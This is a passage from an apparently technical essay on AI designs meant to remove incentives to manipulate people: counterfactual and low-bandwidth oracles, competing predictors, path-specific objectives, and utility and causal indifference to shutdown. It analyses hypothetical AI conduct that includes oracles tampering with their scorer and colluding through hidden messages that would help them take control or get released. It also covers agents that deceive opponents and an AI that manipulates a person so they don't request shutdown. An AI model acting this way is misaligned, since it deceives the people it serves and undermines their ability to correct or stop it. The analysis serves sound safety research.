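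In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) suggests asking the AI for two predictions, one that assumes an erasure and one that doesn't, and using the gap between them to estimate how far the prediction could manipulate the outcome. For the company that earns 6, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5.

The gap is a useful warning sign but an unreliable measure. The bank has two self-confirming forecasts. If the risk is 5% when nobody reads the forecast, the gap is either 0 or 90 percentage points, depending on which self-confirming forecast the AI finds. The intensive care unit has no self-confirming forecast, so there is no gap to measure. A large gap may also reflect a helpful effect, such as people acting on a warning.

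### Is the answer useful once someone has read it?

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer, an approach it attributes to Bengio and colleagues (2024) and Fornasiere and colleagues (2026). The assumption becomes false once the person who asked reads the answer, as they knew it would. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer doesn't describe the world they are in.

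How serious this is depends on the question. People who ask about future risks usually want to prevent them, so they want predictions that will turn out to be false, as Holtman notes. Suppose the patients in Hudson's example get only ordinary care when nobody reads the forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports a 90% risk, the doctors provide extra care, and the risk falls to 20%. The forecast is far from the final outcome, but it leads to the right decision. The drawback is that patients whose forecasts are erased don't get the extra care.

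In other cases the unread answer leads to the wrong decision. Zezulka and Genin describe a model, based on a study in Pittsburgh, that predicted the risk of death for pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. A counterfactual oracle could give the same low estimate, which would be correct as long as doctors went on treating asthma patients as before. But if doctors used the estimate to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home, where more of them would die. Zezulka and Genin argue that in cases like this a model should predict the outcome of each available decision, such as admitting the patient or sending them home.

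*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* instead keeps the question of what will happen after someone reads the answer. A forecast p for an event is consistent if the event has probability p after people read the forecast. As with the bank, several forecasts may be consistent, and the paper treats choosing among them as itself an act. Its oracles can therefore report a set of answers instead of choosing one.

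The counterfactual oracle is also limited to questions that an automated system can check. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment after an erasure, when nobody has seen the oracle's answer, or there will be no result to score. Questions about distant outcomes take too long to check. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a plan to secure a healthy climate a century from now.

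### More than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't help much if people can read another's. Suppose two laboratories each run a counterfactual oracle on the company that would earn 6, and people act on whichever prediction they can see. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the profit usually depends on the second oracle's prediction, so the first does best by predicting roughly 4.2 plus 60% of the second's prediction. The second oracle is in the same position. If each laboratory independently hides 10% of its answers, both oracles settle on about 9.5. As the laboratories hide answers less often, the predictions approach 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was meant to avoid.

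Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe this problem with an example of two AI companies that ask their own oracles about semiconductor prices. It can also arise with a single oracle, because people who don't receive an answer may ask again in different words, and the first answer's score will then depend on how they react to the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid people from asking another oracle the same question after an erasure.

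If the laboratories coordinate, they can use one random event to hide both answers. In the company example, both oracles then predict 6 again. This doesn't work for an oracle that a competitor runs in secret. Hudson and Treutlein consider asking about a world in which oracles can't exist. Such a world might be too different from ours for the answer to be useful, and nobody knows how to train an oracle on it, because no random event can create it even occasionally. They also consider replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simple system that always gives the same set of probabilities. This stops the oracle from searching for self-confirming predictions and keeps the imagined world closer to the real one, as long as the oracle can't choose its replacement.

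Oracles that expect similar systems to reason as they do might trade favours. Each could use the last few digits of its answer to encode the design of an AI that would take control and give the other oracle the maximum reward. People could read one oracle's message while the other's answer was hidden and not yet scored. A shared erasure event would remove this opportunity only if each oracle was sure that the event covered every other oracle. The scenario depends on strong assumptions about how the oracles reason, but it shows that an oracle scored only on unread answers can still benefit from influencing people who read a different answer.

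### Attacks on the scorer and rewards from later episodes

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in machine learning terms. An erased answer is one that the system has selected for training. A process that the oracle can't influence produces the correct answer, and a program measures how far the oracle's answer is from it. The oracle never stops learning, so it can adapt as the world changes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar procedure that Paul Christiano had earlier proposed for overseeing AI systems. In that procedure, the decision to use a case for training comes after the AI has acted on it. If the AI can't predict this decision, it can't limit its good behavior to the training cases.

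Early in training, an oracle might produce a harmful message by accident, and people would probably read it because erasures are rare. The chance is tiny, however, because nothing in the training favours such a message. Another problem is that the oracle gets zero reward whenever people read its answer, and a learning system could process those zeros as if they measured the answer's quality. Designers can avoid this by skipping the update whenever people read an answer. They can also train the oracle on past data before anyone uses it.

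A more serious objection is that the design moves the problem from people to the machine that scores the answers. Dai argued that this machine could be secure, because it only stores an answer and calculates a distance. In the discussion below his post, Alex Turner replied that the calculation runs on a physical system that the oracle might be able to tamper with. Even if that system were hard to hack, people would still be running an AI that is looking for ways to do harm. Dai suggested that the risk was at least much smaller than if people read the answers before scoring them.

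Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't select for tampering with the scorer. He saw the danger as part of the separate problem of whether a trained model adopts the objective it was scored on. Dai came to think that this problem was harder than he had first assumed. Even a model whose objective really is to minimize the distance between its answer and the correct one could do so by changing the correct one. The designers need what Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", a model that acts as if it had no influence over the correct answer even if it has found a way to gain some.

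Dai also describes an oracle that predicts that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its rewards. The oracle might then give answers that help its future controller at the expense of the person asking. For reasons like these, he rejects Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their oracles are both safe and useful.

The design also assumes that the oracle optimises only its score on the current question. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer ends the episode, but an oracle that also optimised its scores in later episodes could use a read answer to improve them. A commenter on Dai's post described a training method that would produce such an oracle by leaving the model unchanged after each success and scrambling it completely after each failure. Models whose behaviour makes future episodes easier would survive longest. Christiano replied that most algorithms in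 common use roughly converge on maximising the reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that training could still produce a model with longer-term objectives, perhaps because such models are simpler or easier to find.

### Limiting the number of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they believe are safe. In the simplest version, it can only say yes or no. This limits how the oracle can affect its readers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence them. If the oracle names a share as the one that will rise most over the next week, investors may buy that share and make the answer correct.

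The design therefore suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. It can also handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't, because people can judge the results themselves. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most likely to succeed, fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

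Several short answers can add up to a dangerous long one. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, which is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. But if they can only check the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets the oracles released. The same danger arises with a single oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions.

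### Conditional predictions and competing predictors

Much of the recent work lets people read the predictions and asks for a separate one for each action they might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists again if the forecaster conditions on observed facts that separate the forecast from the outcome. In the intensive care example, the forecaster would report a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Both figures are correct whichever option the doctors choose.

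The paper also proves that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to draw out these correct forecasts. The intensive care example shows why a single predictor might lie. If it reports honestly, the doctors provide extra care, and its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors provide ordinary care. Its 90% forecast for ordinary care is correct, so its expected squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and nobody tests its false forecast for extra care. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* offers two remedies. One aligns the forecaster's score with the decision-maker's interests, which is possible under certain conditions on the causal graph. The other scores the forecast using an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution of outcomes it produces.

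Hudson instead makes predictors compete. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. A predictor then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because everyone's accuracy improves by the same amount.

Suppose two predictors advise the doctors, who believe the more favourable forecast for each option. If both predictors are honest, the doctors provide extra care and each predictor scores 0. If one predicts a 95% risk with extra care while the other predicts 20%, the doctors still provide extra care. The liar's squared error is larger by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56, so it scores −0.56 and its rival scores 0.56. If both lie, the doctors provide only ordinary care and both predictors score 0. Either could then gain 0.56 by telling the truth, so the joint lie is unstable.

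Hudson proves that with two or more predictors and a suitable decision rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve these results. The incentive to be honest about options that nobody chooses is weaker, because a small lie about such an option doesn't lower a predictor's score as long as the option stays untested.

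He tested the method in a toy environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training let models learn how their predictions affected the decision. Ordinarily trained models became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they had steered the choice towards predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped rising early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. This reduction was faster and larger when the competing predictions came from two slightly different versions of the same model.

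Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this method needs no hidden answers, and its predictions describe what will happen after people act. But the list of actions must be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a prediction that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheaper, so the prediction still influences the outcome. Listing every dish at every restaurant would reduce this effect. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so about ten rounds of halving would cover a thousand options.

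The main theorems also assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson's competing models sometimes disagreed, which did not make them dishonest, but he has not yet tested the method on real-world data.

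## How do path-specific objectives leave out effects that run through the human?

A path-specific objective scores each of the AI's options as if the person's decision would be the same whichever option the AI picked. It needs no compensating reward or hidden answers, and people still read what the AI writes and act on it as usual. For the adviser, this can mean holding the manager's chance of approval at 0.5. The plain report then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the slanted one 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so the adviser sends the plain report.

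Somebody has to choose the 0.5, though, and much of the difficulty with these designs lies in that choice.

### Ignoring one channel

An early version of the idea takes the figure from the AI's own behaviour. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) considers an AI that should maximise U(C), a score that depends on an outcome C, while ignoring any effect that passes through another variable, B. The rule splits the AI's action in two. An action A, drawn from the AI's actual policy d, determines B. A separate action A′, drawn from a candidate policy d′, determines everything else. The candidate's score is

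v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where B follows P(B | do(A)) and C follows P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The policy d is optimal if no candidate policy scores higher than d when B stays as it is under d.

In the adviser example, B is the manager's answer, and only the plain report passes the test. If the adviser's policy is to send plain reports, the manager approves with probability 0.5, and switching to a slanted report with that probability held fixed would lower the score from 5 to 4. If its policy is to send slanted reports, she approves with probability 0.9 and the slanted report scores 8, but a plain report with the same chance of approval would score 9.

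The definition is circular because the best policy depends on the policy the AI follows. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but the solution may be a random mixture of actions. Taylor and Olah illustrate this with an AI that has a shutdown button and four options. The AI scores a point for each paperclip it makes if nobody presses the button, and scores points for having shut down if somebody does. Making 10 paperclips leads people to press the button.

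| Action | Does a press follow? | Score with a press | Score without one | Score if a press has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 | No | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

No single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and without a press it would have scored more by making paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people do press the button, and it would have scored more by shutting down. The only solution is to choose between the two actions at random. With the scores above, each must have probability 0.5, so that a press also has probability 0.5 and the two actions' expected scores are equal.

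The rule achieves its purpose, because the AI has no reason to press or destroy the button. But the AI gets the 5 points only in an imagined world where the press doesn't depend on its action. In the real world, it always scores 0, because it either shuts down when nobody wanted it to or makes paperclips and triggers a press. Destroying the button would have earned it 9 points in the real world. Designers should be willing to lose those 9 points, but they would hardly want an AI that randomly shuts itself down half the time.

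A comment on the post describes another drawback. Suppose a coin lands before the AI acts, and people will press the button if it shows heads. The AI scores if it makes a paperclip and a press follows, or if it makes a staple and no press follows. An AI that saw the coin could score every time. But under the rule, B comes from a separate run of the world with its own coin toss, so the AI treats a press as a fifty-fifty chance whatever it has seen. If paperclips are worth slightly more than staples, it always makes paperclips. The rule removes the AI's incentive to influence the button, but it also makes the AI ignore evidence about what people will do.

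*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) suggests the simpler approach of cutting the arrow from the action to B and giving B a preset distribution. This removes the circularity, and the AI always has a best single action. If the preset chance of a press is 10%, making 10 paperclips scores 9, more than any of the other three actions.

One objection in the comments is that a preset distribution may have little to do with what the AI actually does. If the designers derive it from random behaviour that never leads anyone to press the button, the AI will assign a very low probability to a press and won't check whether one has happened. In the example above, the AI plans for a 10% chance of a press and then takes an action that makes a press certain. One remedy is to recalculate the distribution after every step from what the AI has done so far. But an AI that expected these updates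 might prefer to rewrite itself to keep the current distribution, because its current calculation treats B as unaffected by any later update.

### Preparing for either decision

The designers can also tell the AI how much weight to give each decision instead of estimating how likely each one is. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a way to do this with a button and a three-sided die. A hidden mechanism blocks the button with a tiny probability, another presses it with the same probability, and otherwise the button works normally. The AI can see whether the button is down but not how the die landed, and its score counts only in the two rare cases. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the AI gains nothing from it. The erasure event serves a similar purpose for a counterfactual oracle.

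If this design gives nearly all the weight to the case without a press, the AI behaves much like one with utility indifference. If it instead weights the two cases by the real chance of a press under the AI's own policy, it becomes the rule Taylor developed earlier with Olah.

Carey and Everitt call the design causal indifference and give the two cases equal weight. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

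E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

As before, H=0 is a request to shut down, H=1 is no request, and R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards. The do-notation means that the request is set from outside, so nothing the AI does beforehand can change each term's weight.

To see how this differs from utility indifference, suppose the adviser can write a fallback plan before the manager answers. Writing the plan subtracts 1 point from the adviser's score and adds 6 if the manager refuses. Slanting the report still subtracts 1 point.

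| Adviser's choice | Score if approved | Score if refused | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report, no plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain report and a plan | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Slanted report, no plan | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Slanted report and a plan | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A causally indifferent adviser and an adviser with utility indifference both send a plain report, but only the causally indifferent one writes the plan. The other chooses its first action as if approval were certain, so it expects writing the plan only to lower its utility. Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference gives an AI a reason to stay able to obey a shutdown request, which includes not building other agents that would ignore one.

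They also prove that such an AI will obey a shutdown request. Let the shutdown reward be −k if the AI fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds. A policy that fails with probability δ after a request loses kδ points on average. Because the normal reward is bounded, a large enough k makes this loss outweigh anything the AI could gain by disobeying. The proof assumes that at least one obedient policy exists and that the person will request shutdown when they should.

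### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea from single events, such as a shutdown request, to things like a person's political views, which develop over months and affect much of what the person does. At each time step, they divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. The designers are content for the AI to pursue rewards by changing S, but they want it to have no incentive to change Z.

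The delicate part, Z, is hard to write a reward for, and the reasons vary. There may be no acceptable ranking of people's views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe a ranking that does exist. They may be unable to enforce the reward if Z is the mechanism that calculates it and the AI could alter that mechanism. The law may forbid the reward, as when Z is the price of an asset and deliberately raising it would be market manipulation. Or the designers may want a division of roles, as when a judge has to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

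Simply leaving Z out of the reward doesn't work, because Z can affect S, as users' opinions affect their clicks.

Path-specific objectives use Judea Pearl's concept of a path-specific effect. An ordinary causal effect compares the outcome of an action with the outcome of a default action. A path-specific effect makes the same comparison but lets the action's influence spread only along chosen arrows in the causal diagram. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried under the default action.

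In the adviser example, we take the plain report as the default and leave out the arrow from the report to the manager's answer. We can then compare the two kinds of effect in each of the manager's ten frames of mind.

| Manager's frame of mind | Number out of ten | Full effect of slanting | Effect with her answer held at the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves either way | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Approves only after a slanted report | 4 | +9 | −1 |
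| Refuses either way | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | +3 | −1 |

Slanting the report raises its original score from 5 to 8, a full effect of +3. That is a gain of 4 through the manager minus a loss of 1 for the work of slanting. The path-specific effect keeps only the loss. Adding it to the plain report's score of 5 gives the slanted report a 4, while the plain report stays at 5, which are the figures at the start of this section.

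Farquhar and colleagues define a path-specific objective as this effect on the AI's total score. For an action a and a default action ā, they show that, apart from a constant, it equals

U(a, π, Z_ā).

This is the total score if the AI takes action a and then follows policy π, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after ā. Fixing the later policy reduces a long series of decisions to one, so the graphical test for incentives applies.

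The path-specific objective removes the arrows into Z from the AI's current and later actions. It also removes the arrows from S to Z, because otherwise the AI could change a person's views by changing their surroundings. No path then leads from the AI's action to Z, so the AI has no incentive to influence Z, whatever numerical values the diagram is given. This result is about the diagram with the arrows removed, but it applies to the trained AI because an AI trained on the path-specific objective behaves as if it were maximising the ordinary score in that diagram.

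The arrows out of Z stay in place, so an AI can take account of what a person believes, and even earn rewards that depend on it, without gaining from changing it. The arrows into Z still exist in the real world, so the AI may still change the person's beliefs as a side effect. The design relies on stability, the assumption that such side effects are unlikely to do harm.

### Setting the baseline

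The values assigned to the delicate state are the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set it.

| Baseline | How the designers set the delicate state | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | They simulate how it would develop if a trusted policy were acting | A good simulation of the whole system |
| Rule for the state | They assume a rule for how it normally changes | Knowledge of its usual course |
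| Fixed state | They keep it at a recorded value | A record of the state, and little expected change |

They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and the other two as rougher substitutes. In the adviser example, the designers could work out how often the manager would approve after a plain report, assume that her approval rate falls by a certain amount towards the end of each budget year, or use her inclination before the adviser wrote anything. All three require some way of observing her inclinations, which is hard when the delicate state is a belief.

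An inaccurate baseline may not matter. Slanting the report loses the adviser 1 point whether the manager approves or refuses, so the plain report scores higher at any approval rate. But suppose the adviser can also hire staff in advance, which gains 3 points if she approves and loses 4 if she refuses. At the true approval rate of 0.5, hiring loses half a point on average. With a baseline of 0.9, it appears to gain 2.3 points, so the adviser hires the staff. The wrong baseline leads the adviser to a poor decision but gives it no reason to influence the manager.

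The AI's reason to slant its reports returns if the baseline depends on its action. Suppose the designers estimate the approval rate by asking the manager's opinion after she has read the report. The estimate is 0.5 after a plain report and 0.9 after a slanted one, so the scores go back to 5 and 8. The baseline can also depend on the AI's action indirectly. If the designers use last month's approvals to set this month's baseline, an adviser that plans over both months can gain later by slanting its reports now. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the baseline not depend on anything the action affects. They add that it shouldn't depend on the policy the AI is currently learning either, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a solution would no longer apply. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the delicate state takes the values that the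 AI's behaviour produces.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

For a single step, designers can often calculate the objective from experiments. They can send the manager plain reports, find that she approves half of them, and use that rate to score a slanted report. Over several steps, experiments generally aren't enough to calculate the objective, however much data the designers collect.

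Suppose a recommender can show users a sports story or a science story. Half of users stay on the site after the sports story, and half stay after the science story. Anyone who stays gradually develops a taste for the site's content, and a user later clicks on an advertisement only if they have both stayed and developed that taste. The taste is the delicate state, and the sports story is the default action.

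To score the science story, the designers need to know what share of users would click if they stayed or left as they would after the science story, but had the tastes they would have after the sports story. If the same half of users stay for both stories, the answer is 50%. If sports fans and science fans are separate halves, the answer is zero, because everyone who stays for the science story would have left after the sports story and never acquired the taste. An experiment that shows each user one story gives the same results in both cases, with half the users staying and half clicking.

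Staying on the site causes the problem because it affects clicks both directly and through the delicate taste. The objective keeps the direct effect and discards the effect through taste, so the calculation has to treat the same user as having both stayed and left. Farquhar and colleagues cite Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's general result on path-specific effects, and note that the robust state one step after the action plays this double role in their model.

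A simulator solves the problem because its designers can run it twice with the same random numbers but different actions, which shows how the same simulated user would respond to each. Without a simulator, they have to assume something about how the two responses are related. If they assume that staying for one story is independent of staying for the other, the science story scores 25%. If they don't assume this, they know only that the score is between zero and 50%.

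An error in this figure may lead the AI to choose the wrong story, but it doesn't restore the incentive, because every approximation Farquhar and colleagues propose still leaves the delicate state independent of the action. This is an advantage over utility indifference, where an error in the compensatory reward can restore the incentive.

### The river and the recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. The first is the ice-cream task described earlier, in which the agent earns 1 by taking the long path, or 10 by pushing a person into the river and then taking the short path. The person's position is the delicate state, and the baseline fixes it at its current value.

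While the person is on the path, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay there. Pushing the person into the river therefore gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

The table also gives the score with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which represents what the designers care about. The agent never receives this penalty. In the last row, the agent acts at random 10% of the time.

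| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Takes the long path unless it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

An agent that never took the short path would do slightly worse than the agent in the last row, because it would sometimes push the person by accident and then take the long path needlessly. People may not want an agent to benefit from its own accident, but the agent in the last row has no reason to cause one.

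The second test used a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built to study systems that change their users. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. Every ten steps, a selection process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, which favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

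The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change what people like. They then changed the score used to select networks so that it measured how each network would have done if preferences had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines: preferences stayed at their starting values, preferences developed under random recommendations, or each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grew slightly at every step.

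Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with random recommendations slowing it slightly more than the other two. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and they added less than 15% to training time. The earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step, at first seemed to reduce drift because it slowed learning. It later made the networks more accurate and led to more drift.

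Preferences also drifted when the networks chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender makes this worse by repeatedly showing people their favourite topic, even if it has no incentive to change their preferences. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the objective removes one cause of drift, though only in a simulation where the researchers knew every user's preferences exactly. They couldn't measure whether users were better off, because they had no view about which preferences users ought to have.

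### Earlier designs as special cases

Several older proposals are path-specific objectives with different delicate states and baselines. Farquhar and colleagues identify most of the ones in the table, and Carey and Everitt add causal indifference.

| Proposal | What the AI should not gain from changing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | Fixed state |
| Current reward function | The function that calculates the reward | Fixed state |
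| Counterfactual reward | The function that calculates the reward | Default policy |
| Moving recommenders between groups of users | The users' behaviour | Other groups of users |
| Taylor and Olah's rule | Any chosen variable | The AI's own policy |
| Causal indifference | A shutdown request | Each possible request in turn |

A frozen preference model is a record of what a user likes, made at the start and never updated. The recommender earns points for articles that the model predicts the user will enjoy. If an article makes the user angrier and easier to predict, the recommender earns no more points for later articles than before, because the model still contains the user's old tastes. The design is easy to build, but a user whose tastes change for reasons unrelated to the recommender will keep getting recommendations based on the old ones.

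Scoring an AI by its current reward function works in the same way. The AI judges every future situation by the function it has today, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. A counterfactual reward instead scores the AI by what the function would have become under a default policy, much like the policy counterfactual for the wristband robot. Moving recommenders between groups of users only weakens the incentive to influence them, because each recommender eventually returns to a group it has already influenced. Decoupled approval, in which people give feedback on a different action from the one the AI took, is another example of the same approach.

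Choosing a baseline for preferences means choosing which preferences count, the user's present ones or those they might later have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem with an AI that can change the standards by which people judge it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This is a reason to doubt that a well-chosen baseline will settle the question for a recommender that deals with the same people for years.

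Other researchers have applied the idea to different paths. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action, and uses the same graphical test to prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The method removes paths that run through the future, whereas a path-specific objective can let the AI plan ahead as long as its plans don't gain from changing the delicate state. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action.

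Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, block influence in the opposite direction, from a person to an AI. Their method compares what a language model reports under pressure from a confident user with what it would report in a neutral context, and holds the model to that neutral baseline. This protects the model's report rather than anyone's beliefs. The model should still change its answer when the user offers real evidence. Their benchmark separates evidence from pressure by varying how reliable the user is, so that the same disagreement counts as evidence in one case and as mere pressure in another.

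### When influence is the whole job

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) ran the clearest test of what the method gives up. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, they trained agents to play two small games. In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. Its opponent can't tell which it is, and wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent can defend or retreat. It scores 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

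An ordinary agent always defends. Defending when weak scores 2, because the opponent thinks the agent is strong and doesn't attack. An honest retreat would provoke an attack and score only 1. The researchers then trained an agent in a version of the game where its move didn't affect the opponent's decision. Its move affected only the point for suiting its type, so the agent learned to retreat when weak.

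In the second game, the agent knows a number from 0 to 2, and another player bets on it after seeing the agent's signal. The agent usually scores when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it scores more if the other player bets on a particular wrong number. Because all of the agent's points depend on the other player's choice, every signal scored the same with the arrow removed, and the agent learned neither to deceive the other player nor to tell them the number.

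The adviser would face the same problem if slanting the report took no extra work. Both reports would then score 5, and the objective would give the adviser no reason to prefer the honest one. The adviser in the original example reports plainly because honesty takes less effort there, but the method does not make honesty easier.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results in the second game with shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a higher-scoring policy that passes a test for deception. The agent learned to report the number honestly every time. Shielding can permit honest influence because it tests specifically for deception, but designers therefore need a definition of deception and a reliable test for it. The program could check every possible situation in these games. The researchers note that the games were simple enough to solve by hand,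 and that such checking may become intractable in larger problems.

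## Can an AI with no incentive to manipulate still manipulate?

It can, and changing one number in the adviser example shows how. Until now, slanting the report has taken extra work and lowered the adviser's score by 1. Suppose instead that the slanted report is quicker to write because it leaves out the section on risks, and that this raises the adviser's score by 1 whether or not the manager approves. The slanted report now scores 11 if she approves and 1 if she refuses.

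| Design | Plain report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 10 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 11 |
| Causal indifference | 10 | 12 |
| Path-specific objective, approval held at 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

The compensating payment is still 10, because slanting adds the same point to both outcomes. None of the three corrected advisers gains from the manager's answer. Each would score the same if she answered as she would have after a plain report, so by the formal test they have no incentive to influence her. They slant the report to save work, but this still raises her chance of approving from 0.5 to 0.9.

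This can leave the company worse off than if the manager refused every project. Suppose that five projects in ten are good and worth 4 each to the company, that the other five lose 6 each, and that after plain reports the manager approves only the good ones. The company then gains an average of 2 per project, counting all ten. After slanted reports she also approves four of the five bad ones, and the average falls to (5 × 4 − 4 × 6)/10 = −0.4.

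Some people would hesitate to call this manipulation, since the adviser isn't trying to change her mind. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility rules out *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, so it concerns what the AI intends. Carey and Everitt prefer to define safe behaviour by what the AI does and the consequences, partly because people can test that without looking inside the AI. The distinction hardly matters to the company, because the manager loses the same information either way.

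A counterfactual oracle is less prone to this kind of accident, because a numerical question has one best answer and no easier version. But a correct answer can still change what its readers do, even though the oracle gains nothing from the change. Suppose a weak bank has a 55% chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle answers 55%, depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the risk rises to 95%.

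### An obedient AI and a misled person

Carey and Everitt give a formal example in which both kinds of indifference fail, and Carey repeats it in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). A person is equally likely to want an AI switched off or left running. The AI moves first and can manipulate the person. If it doesn't, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it. If it does, a person who wants shutdown fails to ask for it half the time. The AI then learns whether the person has asked for shutdown and decides whether to shut down.

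| Quantity | When it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward | No request | 1 for running, plus γ for having manipulated |
| Shutdown reward | After a request | −1 for running, 0 for shutting down |
| The person's utility | Always | 0 after shutdown, −4 if the AI runs when they wanted it off |

γ can be any positive number, however small. Utility indifference makes the AI choose its first action as if no request will come. In that case, manipulating yields 1 + γ and leaving the person alone yields 1, so the AI manipulates. Under causal indifference, manipulating adds γ in the imagined world without a request and changes nothing in the world with a request, so this AI also manipulates.

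Both AIs go on to obey every request they receive, but they cause harm by keeping the person from making some requests. In a quarter of all cases, the person wants the AI off, doesn't ask because of the manipulation, and loses 4 units of utility. Carey and Everitt put the person's expected utility under this policy at −1/4. Shutting down straight away would have given the person 0. An AI that obeyed without first manipulating them would also have been safe, because it would have run only when they wanted it to.

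In the example, γ can stand for any benefit that happens to come with manipulation, apart from its effect on the request. The problem can therefore arise even though no sensible designer would reward an AI for manipulating someone. In the adviser's case, γ is the work saved by leaving out the risks. The example proves that indifference alone can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how often manipulation brings such a benefit.

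### What the positive theorems assume

Carey and Everitt also prove that both kinds of indifference are safe under certain conditions. One condition is that the person stays vigilant, so these results don't contradict the example.

A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse in expectation. Write H=0 for a request, U for the person's utility and U_{S=0} for what it would be if the AI shut down. Then vigilance means that

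if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what the person knows], then H=0.

A person who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant. Vigilance is still a demanding condition, because the expectations depend on how the AI really behaves, not on how the person believes it behaves. The manager fails to meet it if we treat her refusal of a project as a shutdown request. After slanted reports, nine projects in ten look acceptable to her, and approving those nine loses the company an average of 4/9, or about 0.44, per project. A vigilant manager would refuse them, but she approves them because she doesn't know what the adviser leaves out.

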